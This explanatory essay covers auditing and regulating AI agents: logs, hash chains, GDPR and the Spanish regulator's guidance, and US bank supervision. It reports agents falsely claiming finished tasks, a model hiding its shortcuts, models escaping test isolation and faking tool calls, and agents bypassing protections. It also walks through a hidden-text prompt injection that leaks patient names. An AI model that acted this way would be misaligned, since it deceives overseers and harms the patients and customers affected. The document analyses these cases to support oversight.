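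| Results | The payment service replied "accepted" | How the tool responded |
| Resulting state | The payment company's record shows €260 paid | Whether the refund happened |

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a similar log for agents that write software. Their format records the model a company requested separately from the model that ran, which would expose some silent updates. But both fields are optional, presumably because some harnesses do not report them. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they report no results from using the format.

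A log can easily omit amounts and recipients. Zhao points to a current draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent requested a refund, but not whether it was for €20 or €2,000.

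*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging versions, inputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share a task. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. For example, a log might show that a manager had the power to stop a refund, but not whether anyone had told the manager to review it.

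### The agent's own account

The table has a separate row for the resulting state because an agent's report of its own work can be false. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, file access and memory, and had twenty researchers interact with them over two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent agreed to delete a confidential email but had no tool to do it. It reset its email program instead and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the mail server. These are case studies, so they do not show how often agents make false reports.

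Some harnesses also save the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can help an investigator decide where to look, but training can make it less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, so an auditor who read only the reasoning could have been misled. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

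A transcript of tool calls is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator should therefore prefer records that ordinary software wrote at the time of the action, and check them against the outside system.

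### Fixing a claim before checking it

A company can have a detailed log and still be unable to prove a simple statement about its agent. Suppose a furniture shop in Dublin tells its customers: "This agent never refunded more than 200 euros without approval." Zhao's method for checking such claims borrows from assurance, the work accountants do when they check a company's statements. Before accepting a job, an accountant asks whether there are suitable criteria to check against and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao asks the same of claims about agents. Somebody must specify four things before anyone looks at the records, and for the furniture shop they might be:

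1. **The policy and its version.** Under version 3 of the shop's policy, an employee must approve any refund that takes the total for an order above €200. The approval must come before the payment and state the order and the maximum amount.
2. **The actions and the period.** The claim covers every refund the agent made to a customer's card in September 2026.
3. **The records and their writers.** The harness writes the agent's log, an approval system run by the finance team records approvals, and the payment company records every card refund.
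4. **The decision rule.** The shop and the auditor agree which findings would lead to which verdict.

Writing the claim out like this removes some ambiguities. If the limit applied to each payment instead of each order, the agent could pay €150 twice on the same order without needing approval. The new wording is also narrower than the shop's original statement, because it leaves out refunds given as gift vouchers. A customer who read the original would probably not expect that exception.

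An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that a refund broke the policy, and supported if they show that every refund was captured and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. The claim "Our agent is safe" cannot receive any of these verdicts because it specifies none of the four things. Records alone also cannot settle whether an agent followed a rule that requires judgement, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. Zhao treats whether the company broke the law or is liable as a separate question from these verdicts.

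Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single €350 refund contradicts the claim if a complete approval log contains no approval for it. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every refund in the month, not just a sample. If a much larger retailer's agent made 30,000 refunds above the limit, and an auditor checked 300 of them at random and found nothing wrong, about 300 of the 30,000 could still be unapproved, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs. Software could match all 30,000 against the approval log if both records include the order and the amount.

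Zhao did not test the method. The main worked example, about an agent that sends emails, uses invented records. The paper's proofs apply to a simplified model in which a company may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any, and independent records are always accurate.

### What the records must show

In the simplest case, the payment company's record lists 1,140 refunds by the furniture shop's agent in September. Of these, 31 needed approval, and the approval log contains a matching approval for each, so the claim is supported. Zhao sets three conditions for this verdict about an agent: an independent record must cover all its actions, each approval must apply to the details of the action, and the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity.

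The agent's own log cannot meet the condition on coverage. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories that produce the same log. In the first, the agent made 31 large refunds, all with approval. In the second, it also made a 32nd without approval and left it out of the log. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The payment company's record solves this problem because it would include the 32nd refund.

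Even an independent record covers only the actions that pass through the system keeping it. If the agent could also send money by bank transfer, the payment company's record of card refunds would not show those transfers. The shop can prevent this by removing the agent's access to bank transfers, so here limiting the agent's permissions makes the log more useful.

A missing record can also leave a claim undecidable. Suppose the approval system lost its entries for 14 September, and the agent paid a €260 refund that day. The agent's log records an approval, but nothing independent confirms it. Whether the refund was approved is then undecidable, and so is the whole claim, even if the other 30 approvals are in order. Calling the refund a violation would be wrong, because it may well have been approved. But if another refund that month demonstrably lacked approval, the claim would be contradicted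 despite the gap.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. For high-risk systems, EU product law puts the burden of proof on the provider, so an undecidable verdict should normally count against the provider. Otherwise a company could benefit from losing its records. This may be too harsh for a shop that has lost one day of approvals. Financial auditors ask whether a gap is large enough to matter, but Zhao omits this step. The shop could fairly report that its records confirm 30 of the 31 approvals and leave one unresolved.

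An approval also has to cover what the agent did. Suppose an employee clicks "approve" on the question "Refund order 7731?" and the agent then pays €480. The approval system records the employee's name and the order number but not the amount. The employee may have been thinking of a €240 refund.

The verdict then depends on the wording of the policy. The shop's policy requires an approval to state a maximum amount, and this approval does not. If the approval log is complete, the claim is contradicted, even if the employee would have approved €480. If the policy had required the employee to approve the amount, but had not required the approval to state it, the verdict would be undecidable. This is a good reason to settle the policy's wording before opening the logs, because afterwards the shop would be tempted to choose the more convenient wording.

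In Zhao's email example, the only sign of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The server that issues permissions has no matching entry, so the email violates the policy. Zhao adds that the user may still have wanted to send it.

Even an approval for exactly €480 does not show that the employee understood the request, especially if it was one of dozens that day. Zhao suggests approving actions in batches instead of one at a time. An employee might approve a list of 20 refunds with their amounts, and an auditor could still check each payment against the list.

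### Why a tamper-evident log can be incomplete

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what their agents did. A common technique is the hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *h*ₙ is its fingerprint. Anyone who alters or removes an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. An outsider who holds a copy of a later fingerprint, called a checkpoint, can detect the change. A digital signature also shows whose key signed the entries.

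Suppose the shop's log contains 30 large refunds with approvals, and every fingerprint and signature is valid, but the payment company's record shows 31. Somebody at the shop may have deleted an entry, recomputed the later fingerprints and signed the log again. A checkpoint from before the deletion would expose this. But if the harness never recorded the refund at all, the chain would be intact and would match the checkpoint. A hash chain can therefore establish that nobody has altered the entries since the checkpoint (integrity), but not that every action has an entry (completeness).

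From the trimmed log alone, the verdict is undecidable, however sound its signatures. The payment company's record lets the auditor go further:

- If it shows that the agent made the extra refund, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is contradicted.
- If the agent and the shop's employees share one payment account, the auditor may be unable to tell who made the refund, and the verdict stays undecidable.
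- If the approval log does contain a matching approval, the claim is supported after all, though the shop has a faulty log to explain.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, from *Hearsay* (2026), on 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, because it seals whatever the harness writes, true or false. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The fabrications also call for caution about Zhao's proofs, which assume that a company's log never contains invented actions. A confused agent might log a refund that never went through, so an auditor should confirm an apparent violation in an outside record before calling the claim contradicted.

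The draft European standard defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can show. A vendor whose logs pass a hash-chain check might advertise their integrity, leading buyers to assume that nothing is missing. Kainan and Hershman, who propose signed logs, acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

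The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao recommends sending important actions through a component outside the agent's control and regularly comparing that component's record with the agent's log. The component could also prevent the violation by refusing any refund without a matching approval.

Zhao's model counts a system as independent even if another team in the same company runs it. That is reasonable when the company wants to know whether its agent misbehaved, but a regulator that suspects the company itself would want at least one record from outside, such as the payment company's.

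A second record is harder to find for some high-risk agents. A refund moves money, so another company has a record of it. If a recruitment agent ranks somebody 40th out of 50, that ranking may exist only inside the recruitment system. The supermarket chain could have its own software save every ranking as it arrives. Article 12 requires logs but doesn't require an independent copy, so the chain would have to ask for this in its contract with the provider.

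## Data protection law: fixed purposes and responsibility for an agent's choices

Every extra copy of a log duplicates the personal data in it, and data protection law limits how much of that data an organisation may hold. In the EU the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept a closely similar law after leaving the EU. Unlike the high-risk duties in the AI Act, these rules already apply, and they cover refund agents as well as recruitment agents.

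Two of the GDPR's principles are hard to apply to agents. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be relevant and limited to what those purposes need. Both are easiest to follow if somebody can list beforehand which data a task needs, but an agent works this out during the task.

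Suppose a dental clinic in Seville uses an agent to answer its email, and a patient asks to move Thursday's appointment. The agent checks the calendar, opens her treatment record to see how long the appointment will take, and searches her old emails for times that suit her. One of those emails mentions her divorce. The clinic did not need that information, but the agent could not tell that the email was irrelevant without reading it.

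In its guidance of 18 February 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises organisations to ask first how the law would treat an office assistant or an outside agency doing the same job as an AI agent with the same data. For example, somebody who needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name. Asking about one name exposes less data, whether a person or an agent does it.

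The comparison is less helpful for what happens after the email is read. The receptionist would probably forget the divorce, but the agent's harness sends the email to a language model, perhaps on another company's servers, and copies may remain in the logs and in the agent's memory. In a January 2026 report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warned about systems that keep information "just because it might be useful in the future", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. An agent can also infer things nobody told it, such as an illness from the hospital visits in an employee's calendar. Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, which have stricter rules.

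A purpose such as "answering patients' email" is too broad to determine which data is necessary, much as Faroldi argued about risk assessment under the AI Act. The AEPD therefore applies data minimisation to each operation within a task. An agent can check the spelling of a reply without the recipient's name, for example, and send it without analysing the text. The clinic could likewise replace the agent's access to treatment records with a tool that returns only the length of the next appointment. The agent would still choose its own steps, but each tool would give it only data that somebody had already judged necessary.

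### Who answers for the agent's choices

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, the party that determines the purposes and means of using personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD treats an agent as one of the means a controller has chosen, so the clinic is responsible for the records its agent opens even though no employee selected them. The clinic can't pass this responsibility to the receptionist who supervises the agent. The AEPD warns that organisations will be tempted to blame the supervisor for failures caused by poor design.

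Outside services need separate analysis. A website that supplies exchange rates without learning who asked has no role under the GDPR. A translation service that receives a patient's email is normally a processor, and a health insurer that receives a claim is a controller in its own right. The clinic has to document these data flows and identify everyone involved, which it can hardly do if the agent finds new services while running. The AEPD suggests a catalogue of approved services that can act as a whitelist. This would make the agent somewhat less flexible, but it would remove much of the difficulty Donnelly saw in the fact that the AI Act does not mention the owners of such tools. The AEPD also objects to agents that, without any control, consent on a user's behalf to things such as a website's use of data.

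Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Moving a dental appointment would rarely count as significant, but rejecting a job application could.

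Adding a human reviewer takes a decision out of Article 22 only if the review is real. The AEPD asks whether the reviewer has the authority, training, independence and time to change the outcome, and has the necessary information, including relevant facts that the system did not consider. This last condition is hard to meet when an agent chooses its own sources. If a recruitment agent never opened an applicant's second reference, the recruiter may not be able to tell from its summary that anything is missing. The recruiter would need a list of the sources the agent could have consulted as well as those it did. Britain relaxed its version of the article in 2025, and in *Next steps* the ICO promised public consultations on new guidance during 2026.

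### Memory that an organisation can separate and erase

The AEPD wants organisations to consider dividing an agent's memory by task, by case and by user. Without these divisions, a customer using a support agent might extract details of somebody else's complaint by asking the right questions. The AEPD also recommends keeping users' personal preferences separate from policy matters. Dabas and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant stored preferences support this advice.

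Each category of stored data should have its own deletion date, and for some tasks the organisation should be able to switch long-term memory off. The AEPD distinguishes this from instructing the model to ignore its stored memory, which leaves the data in place.

People also have rights to see, correct and in many cases erase their data, so the organisation must be able to find it. Deleting one patient's emails is fairly simple, but if the agent has condensed forty patients' complaints into a note about excuses for missed appointments, the clinic may no longer know whose data contributed to it. Labels recording each note's sources would help, and the AEPD recommends adding such metadata to stored information.

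Erasure also conflicts with the regular snapshots that Nannini and colleagues recommend for detecting drift. If a patient's data is erased from the live memory but stays in twelve snapshots, the clinic still holds it. If the clinic edits the snapshots too, they no longer reproduce the agent exactly as it was. The GDPR has exceptions to erasure for legal obligations and legal claims, but a clinic cannot assume that they cover every snapshot it wants to keep. Testing with invented patients avoids some of the problem but makes the test less realistic.

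### The rule of 2

The AEPD also adopts a security rule about combinations of abilities, which it credits to Chromium and Meta. The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, whose developers used a "rule of 2" in 2021 to limit dangerous combinations in browser code. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for agents, consisting of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" drew on both ideas that October. It widened Willison's last element to include any change the agent makes, so it also covers an agent that somebody tricks into deleting files.

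In the AEPD's version, an agent should not do all of the following without human supervision:

1. process input that nobody has checked;
2. access sensitive information;
3. take actions automatically.

The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that replies to email, and the clinic's agent has all three abilities. Suppose a stranger sends it a message with instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up next week's patients and put their names into the web address of an image. The agent reads the hidden text while summarising the message, opens the calendar and writes the address. When the harness tries to load the image, it sends the names to the stranger's server without anyone at the clinic clicking on anything. The AEPD describes both the hidden text and the image trick as known attacks.

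The clinic can remove the agent's freedom to act by having a receptionist approve every reply. But in this attack the data leaves before there is a reply to approve, so the harness must also block images from unknown addresses. The clinic needs to control changes to the agent's long-term memory as well, since the AEPD counts them as automatic actions.

Another option is to let the agent reply on its own but deny it access to the calendar and patient records, so that it could still answer questions about prices and opening hours. Even this fails on a strict reading, because the AEPD says such an agent must have no access to "sensitive information or personal data", and a patient's email contains both. A more workable reading is that the agent must not have access to anyone else's data while it handles the message. An attacker could then extract only what they had sent.

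The clinic could instead remove the unchecked input by having patients book through a form with fixed choices and no free text. The agent could then consult the calendar and confirm appointments on its own. Accepting emails only from known addresses would be weaker protection, since an attacker may control a patient's account or a colleague may forward a harmful message.

The best arrangement is probably two agents, one that answers general questions on its own and another that sees patient records and only drafts replies. Their memories would have to be separate. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in Monday's email could enter a shared note and take effect on Thursday, when an agent with more access reads it, and someone checking the rule one session at a time would not notice.

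An agent can follow the rule and still be unlawful. For example, an agent that only drafts replies could open every patient's record to answer a question about parking. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis.

### Full logs and minimal data

According to the AEPD, logs make an agent's actions traceable, but they can also expose patients' data in a breach or become a detailed record of how each employee works. In Britain, the competition, financial, communications and data protection regulators jointly published *The Future of Agentic AI* as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the paper also calls for auditable records and for agents to see only the data they need.

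Suppose a patient complains that the clinic's agent sent her treatment details to her former husband. An auditor wants to know which record the agent opened, what it wrote and which address it sent the message to. The clinic could have reduced the data in its logs in several ways, and each would affect this investigation differently.

Redaction removes personal details before storage. If the clinic had deleted all addresses, the auditor could not check the recipient. Pseudonyms are a better compromise, because the log can show "recipient 81" while a separate table records who that is. The auditor can follow one person through the log and ask for a name only when necessary. But the text of an email can identify somebody without naming them, and software that removes such passages may also remove the passage that misled the agent.

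If the clinic stores events and contents separately, it can apply different rules to each. One log would record that the agent read message 4417, opened record 208 and replied to recipient 81, while another store held the texts. The AEPD recommends a similar split where several tasks share one language model. The model service would record the origin and type of each request, and only the log for that task would hold the contents. An auditor could then use the service's records to find requests missing from the clinic's log, but nobody outside the clinic could confirm what the agent had read.

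Access limits preserve all the evidence. The clinic might require two people to open a stored message and record each time they do so. This slows the auditor down and, unless a law or contract guarantees access, lets the clinic influence what the auditor sees. An intruder who gets past the limits would also find just as much data.

Retention periods reduce the amount of data kept, but a complaint can arrive after the relevant data has been deleted. If the clinic deletes message texts after 60 days and the patient complains after 90, the event log shows that the agent opened her record and wrote to her former husband, but not what it told him. If the clinic had kept a fingerprint of the deleted reply, the auditor could at least verify a copy he supplied.

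An event log with pseudonyms is often enough to establish what the agent did and on whose authority. The conflict between auditing and deletion is much harder to avoid when an auditor asks why the agent acted, because a hidden instruction is visible only in the original text. A sensible compromise would be to keep the original texts for a short period and suspend deletion in cases that prompt a complaint or an automatic alert. Auditors would still be unable to explain an attack that nobody noticed before the texts were deleted.

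The AEPD also suggests recording a decision's inputs, intermediate data and randomness settings so that someone can repeat the decision. This requires the largest log, and its benefit is uncertain. The AEPD attributes unrepeatable behaviour to poor control of the system rather than to something inherent in agents. This view is too optimistic for agents that use a model hosted by another company, since Rabanser and colleagues found differences between runs even at a temperature of zero.

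### The British enquiries and the limits of "no excuse"

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents* that the ICO had made enquiries but had not found anyone in breach.

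Nevinson's statement about responsibility follows from the definition of a controller. The clinic decided to use the agent, and data protection law does not hold software responsible for its own actions. But a bad outcome is not automatically a breach. The GDPR requires "appropriate" safeguards in proportion to the risk, so a regulator would ask whether the clinic's precautions were reasonable for this kind of agent. The agent's autonomy may then count against the clinic, because several agents are now known to have bypassed their protections, and an organisation can less easily say that it could not have expected this.

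In the same announcement, the ICO admitted that current ways of training models make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of removing a person's details from a model that has already learned from them. Neely takes the admission as a warning that existing rules will not resolve every hard case. But it only weakly supports excusing agents, because it concerns training. A clinic can already block its agent's access to patient records, even though it cannot remove a patient's details from the underlying model.

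The law is less settled on who controls an agent's design. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Its six themes include logging and who counts as a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In July, the government had begun a broader review of whether data law needs more guidance, targeted changes or fundamental reform (*Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, 2026).

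Who counts as a controller matters most for small organisations. Suppose the clinic's supplier decides what the agent remembers, which services it calls and how long logs are kept, and the clinic can't change these settings. The supplier has then determined much of the means of processing, and is arguably a controller alongside the clinic. The AEPD would have the clinic examine the contract, watch for changes to it and consider other products. This advice is reasonable for a hospital group with lawyers, but a clinic with two dentists may have to accept the standard terms or do without the agent.

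## US bank supervision: guidance that leaves agents out

Since 2011, US supervisors have expected banks to do more than take a supplier's word for how their models work. A model here is a program that turns data into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. In April 2026 the supervisors rewrote their guidance on models and left out AI agents.

### What the 2011 guidance expected

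The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. It is usually known as SR 11-7. It followed a financial crisis in which banks had trusted models that underestimated how much losses would coincide, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker.

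Suppose a bank has a model that estimates the chance that a car-loan applicant will default within a year. The bank is also considering an agent that would read applications, ask for missing documents, decide what to check, and approve or refuse each loan.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The default model fits this definition easily. The agent's main output is a series of actions, so it is doubtful whether SR 11-7 ever covered it. Under a footnote, more qualitative approaches fell outside the guidance, but regulators still expected banks to control them rigorously.

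Sound design began with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Developers had to document the theory behind the model and show that their data suited it. They also had to test it with extreme inputs and check that small changes in the inputs did not cause unexpectedly large changes in the output. The bank can state its agent's purpose, but if it rents the underlying language model, it probably can't examine the training data. No accepted theory explains why the agent asks one applicant for a second pay slip and not another. Agents also tend to do badly on the test of small changes, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they rephrased instructions.

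Validation was a check by people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. They needed the expertise to criticise it and enough authority to get it changed, a combination the guidance called "effective challenge". Banks had to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. Independent reviewers can also examine an agent, but its behaviour may drift before the next review.

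Outcomes analysis compared the model's forecasts with what later happened. Suppose the default model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. If the forecasts are right and the borrowers default independently of one another, then:

expected defaults = 1,000 × 0.04 = 40

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

The number of defaults should therefore fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. If 61 borrowers default, the validators have to find out why. The model may be missing something, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case the assumption that borrowers default independently was wrong.

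The agent gives validators much less to compare with outcomes. When it asks for a second pay slip, for example, it makes no forecast that they can check. The bank can count defaults among the borrowers the agent approved, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ordinary credit models have the same problem, but they at least produce a score for every applicant. Defaults also take months or years to appear, and by then the bank may no longer use the version of the agent that approved the loans. SR 11-7 suggested early-warning measures for models with long forecast horizons, and a bank could use similar measures for an agent, such as tracking missed first payments.

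Ongoing monitoring suits agents better. Banks had to check that a model's inputs were still accurate, that only approved people could change its code, and that every change was logged. They compared its results with those of other models and counted how often staff overrode it, because frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, suggested that the model needed revision. A bank can count overrides of an agent in the same way, provided that staff actually review its decisions. Comparing two agents is less informative, because they may handle the same application differently and both be reasonable.

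### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document with the same title, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the old one but applies them to fewer systems. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the two versions, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new one drops the annual review,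 the specific duties of boards, and much of the detail on independence and on models bought from vendors.

The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. SR 11-7 was formally non-binding too, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they didn't follow it. The new text says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models badly.

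Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI stay within the scope. The bank's default model is therefore covered, even if it uses machine learning, while the agent that reads the model's score and acts on it is not. (The European Commission made the opposite choice when it treated agents as covered by the AI Act's existing definitions.)

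Agents are still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. The same footnote says that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. In practice, the bank still has to know where it uses agents, put somebody in charge of them, limit the damage they can do and check that the limits work. If an agent approved thousands of loans with no reason to expect repayment, examiners could treat this as an unsafe practice without deciding whether the agent was a model. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June.

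The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies also plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. There is no sign that they had issued it by early December. The agencies made a broader request in March 2021, together with the regulators of credit unions and consumer finance. *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021), on the news site regreport.info, reports that it asked how institutions used, governed and controlled AI, and what difficulties they had in developing and managing it, which would still be sensible questions to ask about agents.

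### The OCC's questions for examiners

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general, taken from a recent executive order, and does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest.

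The framework bases the level of risk on the possible consequences of a failure, the amount of control the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, more than on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better basis for supervising agents than the April definition of a model, which excludes rule-following software regardless of how much money it can move.

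The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the details in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before using an agent, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes approval before each action from supervision by a person who watches the agent and can intervene. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Some principles of model risk management still apply, but a bank may adapt them for systems that give varying results or that a supplier continually updates.

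The OCC's framework for examiners creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Banks will probably do so anyway, since it shows them what an examiner is likely to ask. The framework is for the OCC's examiners, not those of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

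### Was it right to leave agents out?

The argument for excluding agents is that an unsuitable test can be worse than no test. To validate a loan agent the way it validates a model that predicts loan defaults, a bank would need forecasts to compare with outcomes, but the agent doesn't make any. The bank could give up the agent or invent a measure that met the documentation requirements but revealed little about the risk. The American Banker article agrees with this part of the argument, describing SR 11-7 as built for deterministic statistical models and saying that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

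The same article criticises the agencies for removing one framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. Examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents, so banks must prepare for examinations without an agreed standard. The risks may also be growing. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain them.

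The supporters are right about outcomes analysis, but it was only one part of the old guidance. The other parts included a statement of purpose, independent criticism, limits on use and a count of overrides, all of which are useful for agents. Banks following SR 11-7 also had to consider how models affect one another, which is the problem when agents work in sequence. The agencies could have kept these parts and said forecasts were optional.

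The critics probably overstate what banks lost when April's guidance left agents out. The guidance is not enforceable even for ordinary models, so including agents would have given banks a common template but no new duty. The OCC's framework now offers national banks much of that template. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools to check that AI systems operate safely.

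Whether examiners can use those tools forcefully is a separate dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to formally criticise banks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which excluded agents from their guidance. If Congress or the agencies don't act, a bank's treatment will depend heavily on its examiner.

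### Why did the agent refuse the loan?

Consumer law has no exclusion for agents. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This duty applies whether a loan officer, a model that predicts default or an agent made the decision.

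Articles about AI lending often cite Circular 2023-03 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator. It told lenders that used AI not to pick reasons for an adverse credit decision from a standard checklist unless those were the actual reasons. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with other guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B, and neither the withdrawal nor the 2026 amendments to the regulation changed it.

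Suppose a woman in Ohio applies for a car loan with payments of $300 a month. She earns $4,000 a month from her job and $800 from freelance design work, which she has done for 14 months. She already pays $1,500 a month on other debts. The bank uses three agents, which work as follows:

1. A retrieval agent collects her credit report, her proof of income and the bank's lending policy.
2. An assessment agent reads in the policy that freelance income counts only after 24 months, so it leaves out the $800. Her debt payments would then be $1,800 out of $4,000, or 45% of her income. The bank's limit is 40%.
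3. A coordinating agent refuses the loan and drafts the notice.

But in June the bank had reduced the requirement to 12 months. The old policy was still in the document store, and the retrieval agent found that version. With the freelance income included, her payments would have been $1,800 out of $4,800 in income, or 37.5%, and she would have qualified.

The coordinating agent might write that her credit history is too short. This is a common reason for refusing a loan and may sound plausible to an employee who checks the notice quickly, but it had nothing to do with the decision. "Debt payments too high for your income" is more accurate, since the assessment agent did calculate that ratio. But it leaves out that the agent ignored part of her income, so she would not know to object. The most informative reason is that the bank did not count her freelance income because she had earned it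 for less than 24 months. That would accurately describe what the agents did and give her or a bank employee a chance to notice the outdated rule.

To find that reason, the bank needs several records filed under her application number. These include the income and debt figures the assessment agent used, the documents they came from, the version of the policy the retrieval agent supplied, and the version in force that day. The messages between the agents would show that the $800 disappeared in the second step, and the calculation would show which limit she failed. The bank should also keep the notice and a record of any employee who changed the decision. A log of the coordinating agent alone would contain little more than the 45% and the refusal.

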